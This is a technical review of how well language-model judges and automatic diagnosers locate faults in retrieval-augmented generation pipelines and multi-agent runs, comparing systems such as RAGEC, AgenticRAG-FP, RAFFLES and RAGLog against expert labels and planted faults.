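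Muller and colleagues also found that a judge can agree with a stronger judge overall and still miss specific errors. Two small models matched GPT-4's support verdicts about equally well on ordinary answers, but one passed 53% of the hand-written tests and the other 38%. This matters because researchers often validate a judge by correlation. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, for instance, RAGAS scores correlated with those of two human experts at an average of 0.85 on 50 items. This correlation is good evidence that RAGAS ranks answers sensibly, but weaker evidence that it finds the one bad claim in a mostly good answer.

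Errors that models make naturally are harder to detect than errors produced deliberately for a test. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) found that a small model trained to detect hallucinations had an F1 score of 0.996 on answers that researchers had prompted a model to get wrong, but only 0.66–0.67 on natural ones. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flags that are right, and recall, the share of errors found.) RAGVue's test items were also produced deliberately, so even a good result on them might not carry over to real failures.

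Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, as the judge on their own benchmark of natural errors. It found 82% of the unsupported answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were actually supported. Its F1 fell from about 0.71 on short passages to 0.62 on those over 5,000 characters. Many RAG prompts are longer than that. For example, the six 512-token chunks that Naveed and colleagues passed to the generator would come to roughly 12,000 characters.

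Current models do better, but by less than one might expect. The main public leaderboard, LLM-AggreFact, contains 29,320 human-labelled claims from eleven datasets. It ranks systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught, so guessing scores 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson scored 79.5%, level with the best single model on the leaderboard. A leading general-purpose model, prompted once per claim, scored 79.6% on a sample. Results vary a lot with the material. The top systems reach 87–91% on RAGTruth, a dataset of RAG answers, but only about 60% on ExpertQA, a dataset of experts' questions.

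Even with a score of 88%, about two in three of GauntletScore's flags on RAGTruth were wrong, because most claims in ordinary answers are supported. Only 1,269 of the 16,371 claims were unsupported. GauntletScore caught 91% of those, or about 1,150, but it also rejected 15% of the supported claims, or about 2,280. One of its component models was more lenient, and only about half of its flags were wrong, but it missed a fifth of the unsupported claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found the same pattern with a different checker. It caught 86% of unsupported claims, but only 40% of its flags were correct.

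Flags are more likely to be correct when errors are more common. If 40% of claims were unsupported and GauntletScore's error rates stayed the same, four out of five flags would be correct. Claim-checking is therefore more trustworthy for explaining an answer that a user has already reported as bad than for searching all of a system's output.

Some of the apparent mistakes are errors in the human labels. Chen and colleagues found that their trained annotators were individually right only about 77% of the time, and 89% when two agreed. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined cases from two news-summary datasets where GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both disagreed with the official label. Human adjudicators agreed with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. The adjudicators were two of the researchers and could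 read the models' reasons before deciding, which may have swayed them. Still, a score of 80% on these benchmarks probably somewhat understates the accuracy of the best judges.

An unsupported claim isn't always a serious error. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of RAG on Canadian case law, judges found that at least 20% of the claims in every system's answers lacked support. After reading samples of these claims, the researchers estimated that the true hallucination rate was between 8% and 29%.

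Teams that see many questions about the same documents can improve their judge by giving it a few past answers with the unsupported parts marked. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gave a judge nine other summaries of the same article, in which people had marked the unsupported parts, and its accuracy rose substantially. A company could do the same with past answers about its leave policy.

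### Why the claim is there

Even a perfect judge would identify only which claims lack support. It compares the passages with the answer, and neither shows why the generator wrote what it did.

Ru and colleagues classify invention as a measure of the generator, but their results show that it also depends on the retriever. When they kept GPT-4 as the generator and replaced a keyword-based retriever with a better one based on embeddings, invented claims fell by about a third, from 8.7% to 5.7% of all claims. Correct claims from the model's own knowledge fell from 3.4% to 1.4%. Presumably GPT-4 had been filling gaps that the first retriever left. A developer who blamed GPT-4 for the original 8.7% might have tried other models instead of improving the retriever.

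The remaining 5.7% could have several causes, such as an overlooked passage or a strong memory from training, and the label "unsupported" doesn't distinguish between them. Tools such as *RAGXplain*, which turn such scores into recommended repairs, therefore rely on a guess about the cause.

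## How often do models and human experts blame the same stage?

Leung and colleagues served as the human experts in a comparison with RAGEC (RAG Error Classification), an automatic diagnoser that combines fixed rules with calls to a language model. The experts and RAGEC attributed the error to the same stage for 218 of 377 wrong answers, or 57.8%.

The wrong answers were to questions from DragonBall, a public collection of documents and questions about finance, law and medicine. Leung and colleagues cut the documents into chunks of 128 tokens, a quarter of the size Naveed and colleagues used. Such small chunks may have made chunking errors unusually common. For each question, the pipeline retrieved eight chunks and passed the best five to the generator, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024.

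GPT-4o compared the answers to 3,108 English questions with the reference answers and marked 832 of them wrong. The researchers checked 406 of these by hand and confirmed that 377 (92.9%) were wrong. They report no similar check of the answers GPT-4o accepted, so it may have missed other errors. For each confirmed error, they chose the earliest stage that went wrong, then one or more of their sixteen error types within that stage.

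### How RAGEC chooses a stage

RAGEC first has to establish which chunks contain the evidence. DragonBall identifies only the right document, so GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, reads the question, the reference answer and every chunk of that document, and lists the relevant chunks. It does this ten times, and RAGEC keeps the chunks that appear in at least nine of the lists. RAGEC then works backward through the pipeline and stops at the first stage that meets its test:

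1. **Generation**, if more than half of the evidence chunks reached the generator, or if GPT-4o-mini found no evidence chunks at all.
2. **Reranking**, if the reranker dropped any evidence chunk that the retriever had found.
3. **Chunking**, if the evidence chunks contain fewer than 80% of the key concepts in the question. GPT-4o-mini lists the concepts and checks each chunk for them.
4. **Retrieval**, in all remaining cases.

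The typhoon question shows how the concept check works. The passage about the Pacific mentions "the country" but not the Philippines. If that passage is the only evidence chunk, and the question's concepts are "the Philippines" and "typhoon prone", the chunk contains at most half of them. RAGEC would then attribute the failure to chunking, as Leung and colleagues do.

In RAGEC, the language model finds the evidence and checks the concepts, but the rules use its findings to choose the stage. RAGEC then prompts GPT-4o-mini ten times for the type of error and uses the most frequent answer.

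### The agreement matrix

Each row below shows the stage that the experts chose, and each column shows RAGEC's choice. The cases where they agreed are in bold.

| Experts | RAGEC: chunking | RAGEC: retrieval | RAGEC: reranking | RAGEC: generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | **49** | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 24 | **85** | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | **22** | 10 | 46 |
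| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | **62** | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

A diagnoser that blamed retrieval every time would agree with the experts in 161 of the 377 cases, or 42.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as RAGEC and the experts did. Here it is 28.3%, so kappa is (0.578 − 0.283) / (1 − 0.283), or about 0.41. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

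The reliability of a RAGEC verdict depends on the stage it names. The experts agreed most often with its retrieval verdicts (85 of 127 cases) and least often with its reranking verdicts (22 of 45). When RAGEC attributed a failure to the generator, the experts agreed in only 62 of 122 cases, and in 40 of the other 60 they blamed retrieval.

On the simpler question of whether the fault lay in the generator or an earlier stage, RAGEC matched the experts in 286 cases. Always blaming an earlier stage would have matched them in 284.

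Chunking and retrieval failures are hard to tell apart because a badly split chunk is also hard to find. If the two count as one stage, agreement rises to 67.6%.

RAGEC's totals for each stage are closer to the experts' than its individual classifications are, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. RAGEC and the experts both attributed about a fifth of the errors to chunking and an eighth to reranking. But the experts attributed 43% to retrieval and 25% to generation, while RAGEC attributed 34% to retrieval and 32% to generation. A team that used RAGEC to decide what to fix first could easily miss that retrieval was the biggest problem.

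### Why RAGEC leans towards the generator

Suppose a question asks for the prison terms of three defendants, each in a separate chunk, and the retriever finds only two of the chunks. Two thirds of the evidence is enough for RAGEC to attribute the missing term to the generator, even though the generator never received it. The experts would presumably attribute the failure to retrieval, as would *RAGExplorer*, whose retrieval check requires 70% of the evidence. Leung and colleagues set a lower threshold because several chunks may contain the same fact, in which case the generator doesn't need them all.

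RAGEC also attributes the failure to the generator whenever the documents don't contain the answer, since there are no evidence chunks to find. But Leung and colleagues trace some of these failures to earlier stages in their own examples. In one, the pipeline was asked which stock exchange lists a company called Retail Emporium, and it answered New York even though the documents didn't contain the answer. Leung and colleagues call this a reranking error because the reranker ranked irrelevant chunks about New York highly. In a similar case, they blame chunking because the chunks held so much tangential material that the generator used some of it instead of declining to answer.

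The order of the tests also affects which stage is blamed. When two stages fail, working backward tends to put the blame on the later one, whereas the experts' rule tends to put it on the earlier one. Some of the 40 disputed cases may therefore come from different definitions of responsibility rather than a mistake about what happened in the run.

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) measured how much the order of checks can affect the classification of language models' errors on maths problems. A classifier checked each failure for several types of error in a fixed order and assigned the first type that fitted. Half of the failures (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one type. Across the six possible orders, the share of failures assigned to one of the types ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

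### Letting the model choose the stage

Leung and colleagues also tried two designs that gave GPT-4o-mini more freedom. In the simpler one, the model received the question, the reference answer, the pipeline's answer, and the retrieved and reranked chunks, and chose one of the sixteen error types in a single step. The stage implied by its choice matched the stage the experts blamed in 41.1% of cases, slightly less often than if it had always blamed retrieval.

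In the other design, the model examined the stages in order, starting with chunking, and stopped at the first error. This is closer to the experts' rule, but agreement was only 47.5%, and the model identified no chunking errors correctly. At the chunking step, it received the question, the reference answer and the chunks of the right document, but not the pipeline's answer or the retrieved chunks, so it couldn't determine whether a badly split chunk had done any harm.

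Many developers give a chatbot the trace and ask what went wrong, which is most like the single-step design. So 41.1% is probably a better estimate than 57.8% of how often an unaided model of that generation agrees with experts. RAGEC's score may also be slightly inflated, because Leung and colleagues chose its design for its agreement with these same labels.

### Ten votes for the wrong answer

People often judge how far to trust a model's answer by asking for it several times, but RAGEC's answers were more consistent with each other than with the experts' labels. The winning type received an average of 8.7 votes out of ten, and all ten votes were for the same type in 388 of the 832 errors (47%). The winning type matched the experts' label in only 40.3% of the cases the experts had checked.

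Some unanimous verdicts must therefore have been wrong. If unanimous verdicts were as common among the checked errors as in the full set, at least one in seven of them was wrong. The proportion would be that low only if every correct verdict was unanimous, so it is probably much higher.

The votes agree so often partly because the model has few options. The rules have already determined the stage, and the prompts for chunking, retrieval and reranking include an instruction to assume that an error occurred at that stage. The model then picks from two error types for reranking, three each for chunking and retrieval, or eight for generation. If the stage is wrong, all ten votes are wrong. The type was right in about 70% of the cases where the stage was right (40.3 / 57.8).

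Even a correct error type often adds little information beyond the stage, because one type dominates each stage. Nearly all the chunking errors, for instance, were "context mismatch", the type in the typhoon example. Together, the four dominant types account for 667 of the 832 verdicts.

### From 832 errors to 534

Leung and colleagues used RAGEC's totals to decide how to improve the pipeline. They replaced the fixed-length chunks with chunks that follow sentence boundaries, and increased the number of chunks retrieved and passed to the generator. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, and the share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%.

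| Stage blamed by RAGEC | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

The drop in the total is good evidence that the changes helped, but much weaker evidence that RAGEC's diagnoses were correct, because Leung and colleagues didn't compare these changes with ones chosen without RAGEC. Better chunking and more chunks are among the first things an engineer might try anyway. Leung and colleagues also made the changes together, so the result doesn't show which ones worked. They tested the new pipeline on the same questions whose errors had guided the changes.

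The counts for each stage are harder to interpret than the total. When a pipeline passes more chunks to the generator, the generator is more likely to receive more than half of the evidence. When it does, RAGEC classifies any remaining error as a generation error. Some retrieval errors may therefore have become generation errors, which would help explain why generation errors rose slightly while the other counts fell.

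### How reliable are the experts?

The comparison treats the experts' labels as correct. Leung and colleagues, who also wrote the list of error types and built RAGEC, did all the labelling themselves instead of crowdsourcing it, because annotators had to understand what every stage does. They don't report how often two of them chose the same stage for the same answer, so the highest score RAGEC could have achieved is unknown. If 80% of the labels were right, for instance, a perfect diagnoser would match only 80% of them.

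Studies of related tasks suggest that such labels can be unreliable. For *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual test set for RAG judges, three annotators sorted the unsupported sentences in ten RAG answers into detailed types of mistake and agreed very little. With three types of mistake, agreement was still only 0.45 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement reached 0.81 for broad labels such as "supported" and "not supported", after the researchers added a flow chart and an option for sentences that were hard to judge.

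People also find it hard to agree on where the first error is. *How2Everything* (2026) asked annotators to find critical failures in step-by-step instructions. They agreed poorly on where the first failure was (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.307), so the researchers recorded only whether each set of instructions contained a failure. On this simpler question, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of annotators 83.0% of the time, compared with 84.7–88.5% for individual annotators.

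*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) describes a task closer to RAGEC's, in which three annotators looked for the decisive error in long logs from teams of AI agents. They each spent 23 to 31 hours and were uncertain about 15–30% of their labels. RAGEC's experts had an easier task in one respect, because they chose from only four stages.

Marking unsupported claims is a narrower task than identifying the stage that failed, but its labels can also change on review. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examined a revised version of RAGTruth, whose labels differ from the originals in 1,546 cases. In 676 of those, the original annotators had marked no unsupported text. The most common addition was a claim that generalized beyond its source.

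### Would a stronger model agree more often?

Leung and colleagues presented their work at a conference in March 2026, but the model they used, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. They expect agreement to rise as models get better at reasoning over long inputs, which seems likely. Their labelled answers are public, but researchers who used stronger models to diagnose RAG failures have not rerun the comparison.

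*RAGalyst* (2025) used GPT-5 to classify the reasons for failures in three specialist subject areas, using categories based partly on Barnett and colleagues' seven failure points. The researchers checked GPT-5's judgments by hand on ten questions from each area, too few to estimate how often it agrees with experts.

Naveed and colleagues adopted Leung and colleagues' error types, added two more, and had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge every stage of 3,134 runs. Both judges saw the reference answer and the marked evidence. They agreed on 94% of their decisions about individual stages, with a kappa of 0.72. Kappa was lower for the rewriter (0.47) and for the embedder (0.27), which was rarely at fault.

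The 94% agreement rate looks high partly because most stages work properly, so two judges who seldom report a fault will usually agree. In 367 of the 1,500 ordinary test runs, a third model had to settle a disagreement.

Naveed and colleagues didn't check the test labels against human labels. They reviewed 64 training runs in which the answer was correct and the judges had faulted the generator only for unsupported statements. They changed 19 of those labels. These runs were doubtful to begin with, so the judges' overall error rate is probably lower than 19 in 64.

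A model's instructions may matter as much as its strength. Beesetty had Claude Sonnet 5 and native speakers of eleven languages judge the same 179 solutions to maths problems. Claude and the speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (κ = 0.93), but hardly at all on whether a wrong solution showed a particular error, which was to notice a key detail and then drop or misuse it (κ = 0.09). People could recognize this error fairly well, since a second set of native speakers agreed with the first at κ = 0.66, excluding cases they found unclear. When Beesetty gave Claude the same instructions as the people, its agreement with the second set rose from 0.15 to 0.64.

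A similar test for RAG would give a current model the whole trace, the reference answer and the experts' rule that the earliest faulty stage is responsible. In their stage-by-stage design, Leung and colleagues applied that rule, but they used GPT-4o-mini and never showed it the whole trace at once.

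## Can a model find a fault that was planted on purpose?

Planted faults avoid the uncertainty of experts' labels. Pothuru and colleagues used them in a benchmark, AgenticRAG-FP, to test methods for diagnosing failures in agentic RAG. Their LLM judge did no better than guessing when the planted fault was missing or misleading evidence, and only slightly better than guessing when it was a single altered fact.

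### Planting a fault in the middle of a search

The agents in AgenticRAG-FP answer multi-hop questions. Pothuru and colleagues alter what the agent sees at one hop and then let it continue, so the agent itself chooses every later search in response to the altered input. If the run ends in a wrong answer, each diagnoser receives the complete trace and has to identify the altered hop.

The planted faults are either structural faults or changed facts. A structural fault removes the retrieved passages, replaces them with off-topic documents, or adds a false claim or outdated evidence to them. A changed fact is subtler because the passages stay relevant and only one name or number is replaced with a wrong one. The researchers' software changes the answer itself if it appears in the passages. Otherwise, the software looks for a name to change that the agent used in a later search.

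In one example, the question asked for the president of the new country that set up a Commission on Truth and Friendship with the country where Satyo Husodo was born. In the undamaged run, the agent found in three hops that Husodo was born in Indonesia, that Indonesia's partner in the commission was East Timor, and that East Timor's president was Francisco Guterres. Pothuru and colleagues then changed "East Timor" to "Chris Harrison" at hop 2. The agent continued and eventually replied that the president's name was not provided. Four diagnosers examined the altered run.

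| Diagnoser | How it chooses a hop | Hop it named |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | Looks for the words of the correct final answer in each hop's passages, and names the first hop with too few of them | 1 |
| LLM judge | Reads the searches, the passages, the agent's answer and the correct answer, and names the earliest hop where the agent went wrong | 3 |
| Frozen repair | Repeats one hop's search on the undamaged documents, leaves the other hops as they were, and forces a new answer; names the first hop whose repair corrects the answer | 2 |
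| Regenerated repair | Repeats one hop's search in the same way, but lets the agent redo everything after it; names the first hop whose repair corrects the answer | 1 |

Only frozen repair was right. Pothuru and colleagues did not record the reasons for the verdicts, but the coverage rule probably stopped at hop 1 because passages about Husodo's birthplace don't mention Guterres. It would do the same for almost any question whose answer appears only at the end. The judge may have picked the hop where the president's name should have appeared.

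Pothuru and colleagues label the coverage rule "Doctor-RAG" because they adapted it from Jiao and colleagues' system of that name. The rule is not that system's trained diagnoser, so its scores don't measure how well the original Doctor-RAG performs.

### Missing or misleading evidence

For the structural faults, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered three-hop questions from MuSiQue, a public collection. Pothuru and colleagues damaged only runs that had originally ended in a correct answer. The table shows how often each method identified the right hop in the runs that then failed, with two simple baselines at the bottom.

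| Method | Fault at hop 1 (43 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (36) | Fault at hop 3 (21) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| LLM judge | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Frozen repair | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Always naming hop 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Guessing among three hops | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The coverage rule named hop 1 in 96 of the 100 failures, so its score of 0.91 reflects no skill at finding faults. Frozen repair did better than the judge but slightly worse than always naming hop 1.

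The judge's 29% is too close to 33% to say that it did worse than guessing. The comparison also slightly favors guessing, because the guesses are limited to the first three hops, where the fault always is, while the judge could name any hop or none. But the judge's verdicts hardly depended on where the fault was. It named hop 3 in 33% of the failures with a fault at hop 1, 33% of those with a fault at hop 2, and 43% of those with a fault at hop 3.

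Many of these faults should have been obvious. In 61 of the 100 failures, the damaged hop contained no passages or only off-topic ones. The judge was right 29 times in total, so it must have missed at least 32 of those 61.

The judge's prompt may be partly responsible. The judge had to name the earliest hop "where the agent went wrong", and an agent that receives no passages hasn't yet done anything wrong. Its mistake might come one hop later, when it draws a conclusion instead of searching again. A judge that reasoned this way would lose marks for a diagnosis that a developer might find useful. The judge also had to answer with only a stage and a hop number, without first writing out its reasoning.

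### One wrong fact

Pothuru and colleagues tested changed facts with two agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and each model judged the other's runs. The questions came from MuSiQue and a similar collection, HotpotQA. In the HotpotQA runs, the researchers changed facts only at hops 1 and 2. The repair methods could test only two hops per run, so they never reached hop 3.

| Diagnoser | Fault at hop 1 (91 failures) | Fault at hop 2 (51) | Fault at hop 3 (35) |
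|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage rule | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LLM judge | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Frozen repair | 0.88 | 0.59 | not tested |
| Regenerated repair | 0.92 | 0.14 | not tested |

The judge's scores are higher than for structural faults, and they rise from hop to hop. The mix of questions explains part of this. On HotpotQA, where a guess between two hops would be right half the time, the judge found 50 of 83 faults (60%). On MuSiQue, it found 4 of 31 at hop 1, 10 of 28 at hop 2 and 20 of 35 at hop 3, which is 36% across the three hops, or roughly one in three again.

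Even so, the judge's answers depended partly on where the fault was. In the MuSiQue runs with Claude as the agent, the judge named hop 3 for 2 of 20 faults at hop 1, 4 of 18 at hop 2 and 18 of 25 at hop 3. It often recognized a late fault but seldom traced a failure back to an early one.

Early faults may be hard to trace because the false fact tends to disappear. In 117 of the 177 failures, the agent's wrong answer didn't contain the planted value. The agent searched again after the fault in 301 runs, and only 19 of those runs had a later query that contained the value.

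At hop 2, frozen repair found 30 of the 51 faults and the judge found 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They succeeded on partly different runs, so at least one of them found the fault in 36. Having both verdicts could help a developer, but the developer would still need a way to choose between them when they disagree.

### Why a repair can point to the wrong hop

In a run of several hops, the result of a repair test depends on what happens to the later hops.

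Suppose the planted fact had been more plausible, with Malaysia in place of East Timor, and the agent had then searched for Malaysia's leader. Frozen repair would restore East Timor at hop 2 but keep the passages about Malaysia at hop 3. The answer would still be wrong, so the test would miss the fault at hop 2. Pothuru and colleagues point out that the opposite can also happen. Repairing a later hop that contains the answer may correct the result, and the test then wrongly identifies a consequence of the fault as its source. They could not check how often the agents' later searches had changed, so this explanation of frozen repair's errors is plausible but untested.

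Regenerated repair avoids the first problem because the agent searches again using the restored fact. But the method starts at hop 1 and stops at the first repair that works. If the fault is at hop 2, restarting from hop 1 also removes it, because the agent runs a fresh search at hop 2 on undamaged documents. The answer is then correct, and the test wrongly places the fault at hop 1. This probably happened in the East Timor run, and it would explain why regenerated repair found only 7 of the 51 faults at hop 2. Shah's latest-step rule is meant to prevent this kind of error.

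Both methods test hop 1 first, which also inflates their scores (0.88 and 0.92) when the fault is at that hop. Testing backward from the last hop might be fairer. The benchmark's software can do this, but Pothuru and colleagues have not reported results for it.

### Most planted faults did no harm

The agent often recovered from the planted fault, leaving no failure to diagnose. In the structural experiment on MuSiQue, it still answered correctly after 484 of 584 faults (83%). On HotpotQA with the same kind of search, it recovered from all but 11 of 376, which left too few failures to study.

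Changed facts did more damage, especially late in a run. The agents recovered from 71% of those at hop 1 and 70% at hop 2, but only 27% at hop 3. An agent that receives no passages has an obvious reason to search again, but an agent that reads a false fact in a relevant passage does not. If the false fact appears late, the agent also has fewer searches left in which it might find the correct one.

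Agents might recover less often in ordinary use. Pothuru and colleagues altered only the agent's copy of a passage, so a second search could find the correct version. But if a company's collection itself contains an outdated leave policy, every search can return it.

Because so many runs recovered, the structural results are based on few questions. The failures at hops 1, 2 and 3 come from 22, 18 and 10 questions, with little overlap between the three groups. The judge's higher score at hop 3 could therefore reflect easier questions. That score also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 0.19 to 0.71.

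Some of the failures may be due to chance rather than the planted fault. Pothuru and colleagues have not yet reported a control in which the agent resumes without any damage. If 5% of such runs failed anyway, chance would account for about 29 of the 100 structural failures, and no diagnoser could be expected to trace those to the hop where the fault was planted.

The judge, the coverage rule and both repair methods all received the correct answer, an advantage they would seldom have in practice. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini are small models from 2025 and 2024, and a stronger judge might do much better.

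### Failures that nobody planted

Researchers have tested stronger models on the related problem of finding the decisive step when a team of AI agents fails. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced the usual benchmark, Who&When, a set of human-labelled logs of 184 failures that arose naturally in 127 agent systems. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the failures, in runs averaging about nine steps. The other 58 came from hand-built teams, in runs averaging about 50 steps. In the original tests, the best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best method for naming the exact step was right only 14.2% of the time.

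*RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) improved on this by requiring a judge to justify its choice. The judge proposes a step and argues that it was a mistake, that it was the earliest critical one, and that it decided the outcome. Three evaluators each check one of these arguments and give a confidence score out of 100, while a fixed rule checks that the proposed step matches the log. If the combined score from all four checks isn't above 350, the judge tries again with the evaluators' comments.

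With Claude Sonnet 4, RAFFLES raised exact-step accuracy from 29% to 52% on the short runs and from 3% to 22% on the long ones. More rounds raised the long-run figure to 28%. In about a fifth of the short runs, RAFFLES kept the same wrong step through every round because its evaluators were too confident in it. Zhu and colleagues also cite FAMAS, a method that reruns the agents many times. It reached 41% on the long runs with an older model, but only 24% on the short ones.

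Newer models do about as well as RAFFLES when prompted directly, without its extra steps. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them this way in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Model and method | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, single prompt | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, RAFFLES | 52% | 22–28% |
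| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted directly | 43% | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted directly | 51% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 51% | 36% |

The long runs in the newer tests averaged only 29 steps, so the last column probably overstates the progress. The percentages also suggest that Zheng and colleagues used 28 long runs, in which case each run accounts for 3.6 percentage points. Still, a random guess in a nine-step run would be right about 11% of the time, so these models can clearly get useful information from a trace. The near-chance result for the judge in AgenticRAG-FP may well not hold for them.

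Zheng and colleagues also found that smaller models may contain more information than their answers show. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small open models. These classifiers identified the faulty step in 37–48% of short runs, compared with 11–24% for the best prompts on the same models. However, the classifiers were trained on labelled failures, so they may have partly learned where the benchmark's errors tend to occur.

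More elaborate methods now bring modest gains on Who&When. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model map how each step used the results of earlier ones. With GLM-5.2, they found the exact step in 52.7% of all 184 runs, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods. On runs of 33 steps or more, accuracy was only 17.2%. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran RAFFLES and nine other methods on the same models. In their main tests, their method beat the most accurate rival by only about two to three points, but it used 66–90% fewer tokens.

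### Why planted faults can be easier to find

*Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, contains 12,326 planted failures. Its creators replayed successful runs up to a chosen step and injected an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that made the run fail.

Models find planted faults far more often than natural ones. When Deng and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 a whole run in one prompt, it named the exact faulty step in 69.7% of a sample from Who&When Pro but only 17.9% of the runs in Who&When. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple ranking method based on words and fragments of words. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the text runs in Who&When Pro but only 27.1% of the natural failures in another benchmark, TraceElephant. Length accounts for some of this gap, since the runs with planted faults averaged about six steps and the natural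 ones about 27.

Planting a fault can also leave traces that give away its location. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a classifier that read one step at a time and couldn't compare it with the rest of the run. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it still picked the planted step in 95% and 100% of runs. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs because of how the error was injected.

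Models that Xu and Gao trained on those 311 runs learned this shortcut. They scored almost 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao filled in the missing reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, lost at most nine points, but they had started below 60%.

These side effects can change which diagnoser looks best. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures, GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3% overall with a classifier that read only the words of the current step. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. A team that compared them only on planted faults would pick the classifier, despite its much worse performance on natural ones. The type of task may explain part of the difference, because every coding failure in AFTraj was planted.

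Planted faults can still be good training material. *AgenTracer* describes a small model trained both on planted faults and on failures that its developers replayed with changes. On Who&When, the model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18 points.

AgenticRAG-FP avoids at least one of these shortcuts, because the agent itself continues the run after the fault. Its planted faults, such as empty search results or a man's name in place of a country's, are easy to see, but the judge still missed more than half of them.

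## Can faults be found without a reference answer?

RAGEC and the judge in AgenticRAG-FP both had access to the correct answer. A deployed system rarely does, because experts have to write the reference answers and revise them whenever the documents change. A language model can draft test questions with answers, but experts still need to check them, and employees will always ask questions that aren't in the test set. Without a correct answer, a developer often doesn't know which runs failed until a user complains.

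Naveed and colleagues built RAGLog to find faults without a reference answer, and it gives a verdict on every stage of every run. Analyzing a run takes about five seconds and costs about half a US cent, so a company could afford to check every question.

### How RAGLog reaches a verdict

The logs contain the messages that a pipeline exchanges with outside services, such as a request to a language model or a search of a database. A small program between the pipeline and these services copies each message, so developers don't have to change the pipeline's code. RAGLog then works in four steps:

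1. Rules identify the stage behind each message from clues such as the web address and the model's name. A language model handles messages that match no rule. The rules alone correctly sorted all 80,778 messages from the five test pipelines.
2. RAGLog copies the contents into a common format with the same fields for every pipeline, such as the question, the retrieved chunks and the answer. Some pipelines search their database internally and leave no record of it, so RAGLog takes their retrieved chunks from the reranker's input.
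3. A set of checks measures each stage. Rules look for small damage to the wording, such as a missing year or a misspelled name. An embedding model compares meanings, for example to see whether the reranker put the most relevant chunk near the top. Five prompts to a small language model, by default Claude Haiku 5.5, cover problems that take some reading, such as a chunk about a different person with the same name.
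4. Trained classifiers, one for each stage, turn the measurements into verdicts.

One of the five prompts, the evidence-flow check, traces the facts that an answer needs through the pipeline. Suppose an employee asks how much the company will pay for a hotel and when the receipt is due. The model first lists the facts needed, here a price limit and a deadline. It then looks for each fact in the chunks that reached the generator, the chunks that the reranker dropped, and the answer.

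| Where the fact appears | Suspected stage |
|---|---|
| In none of the retrieved chunks | Retriever |
| Only in chunks that the reranker dropped | Reranker |
| In the generator's chunks, but missing or altered in the answer | Generator |

If the price limit reached the generator but not the answer, and the deadline was only in a chunk the reranker dropped, both the generator and the reranker may be at fault. RAGEC traces evidence similarly, but it uses the reference answer to decide what counts as evidence, while RAGLog's model has to infer this from the question.

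Each classifier uses the measurements from all the stages, because a fault in one stage may show up in another. It estimates the probability *p* that its stage is faulty by averaging three statistical models:

*p* = ⅓ *p*(logistic regression) + ½ *p*(boosted trees) + ⅙ *p*(randomized trees)

RAGLog flags the stage if *p* reaches a threshold. Naveed and colleagues set the thresholds on training runs to maximize the F1 score while keeping false alarms to at most 10% of the fault-free cases.

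RAGLog can detect inconsistencies between the stages of a run, but not errors in the documents. An answer copied accurately from an outdated policy would probably pass every check. RAGLog also doesn't examine how the documents were split, so a chunking error like the one in the typhoon example could only appear as a retriever fault. It doesn't support agentic RAG either.

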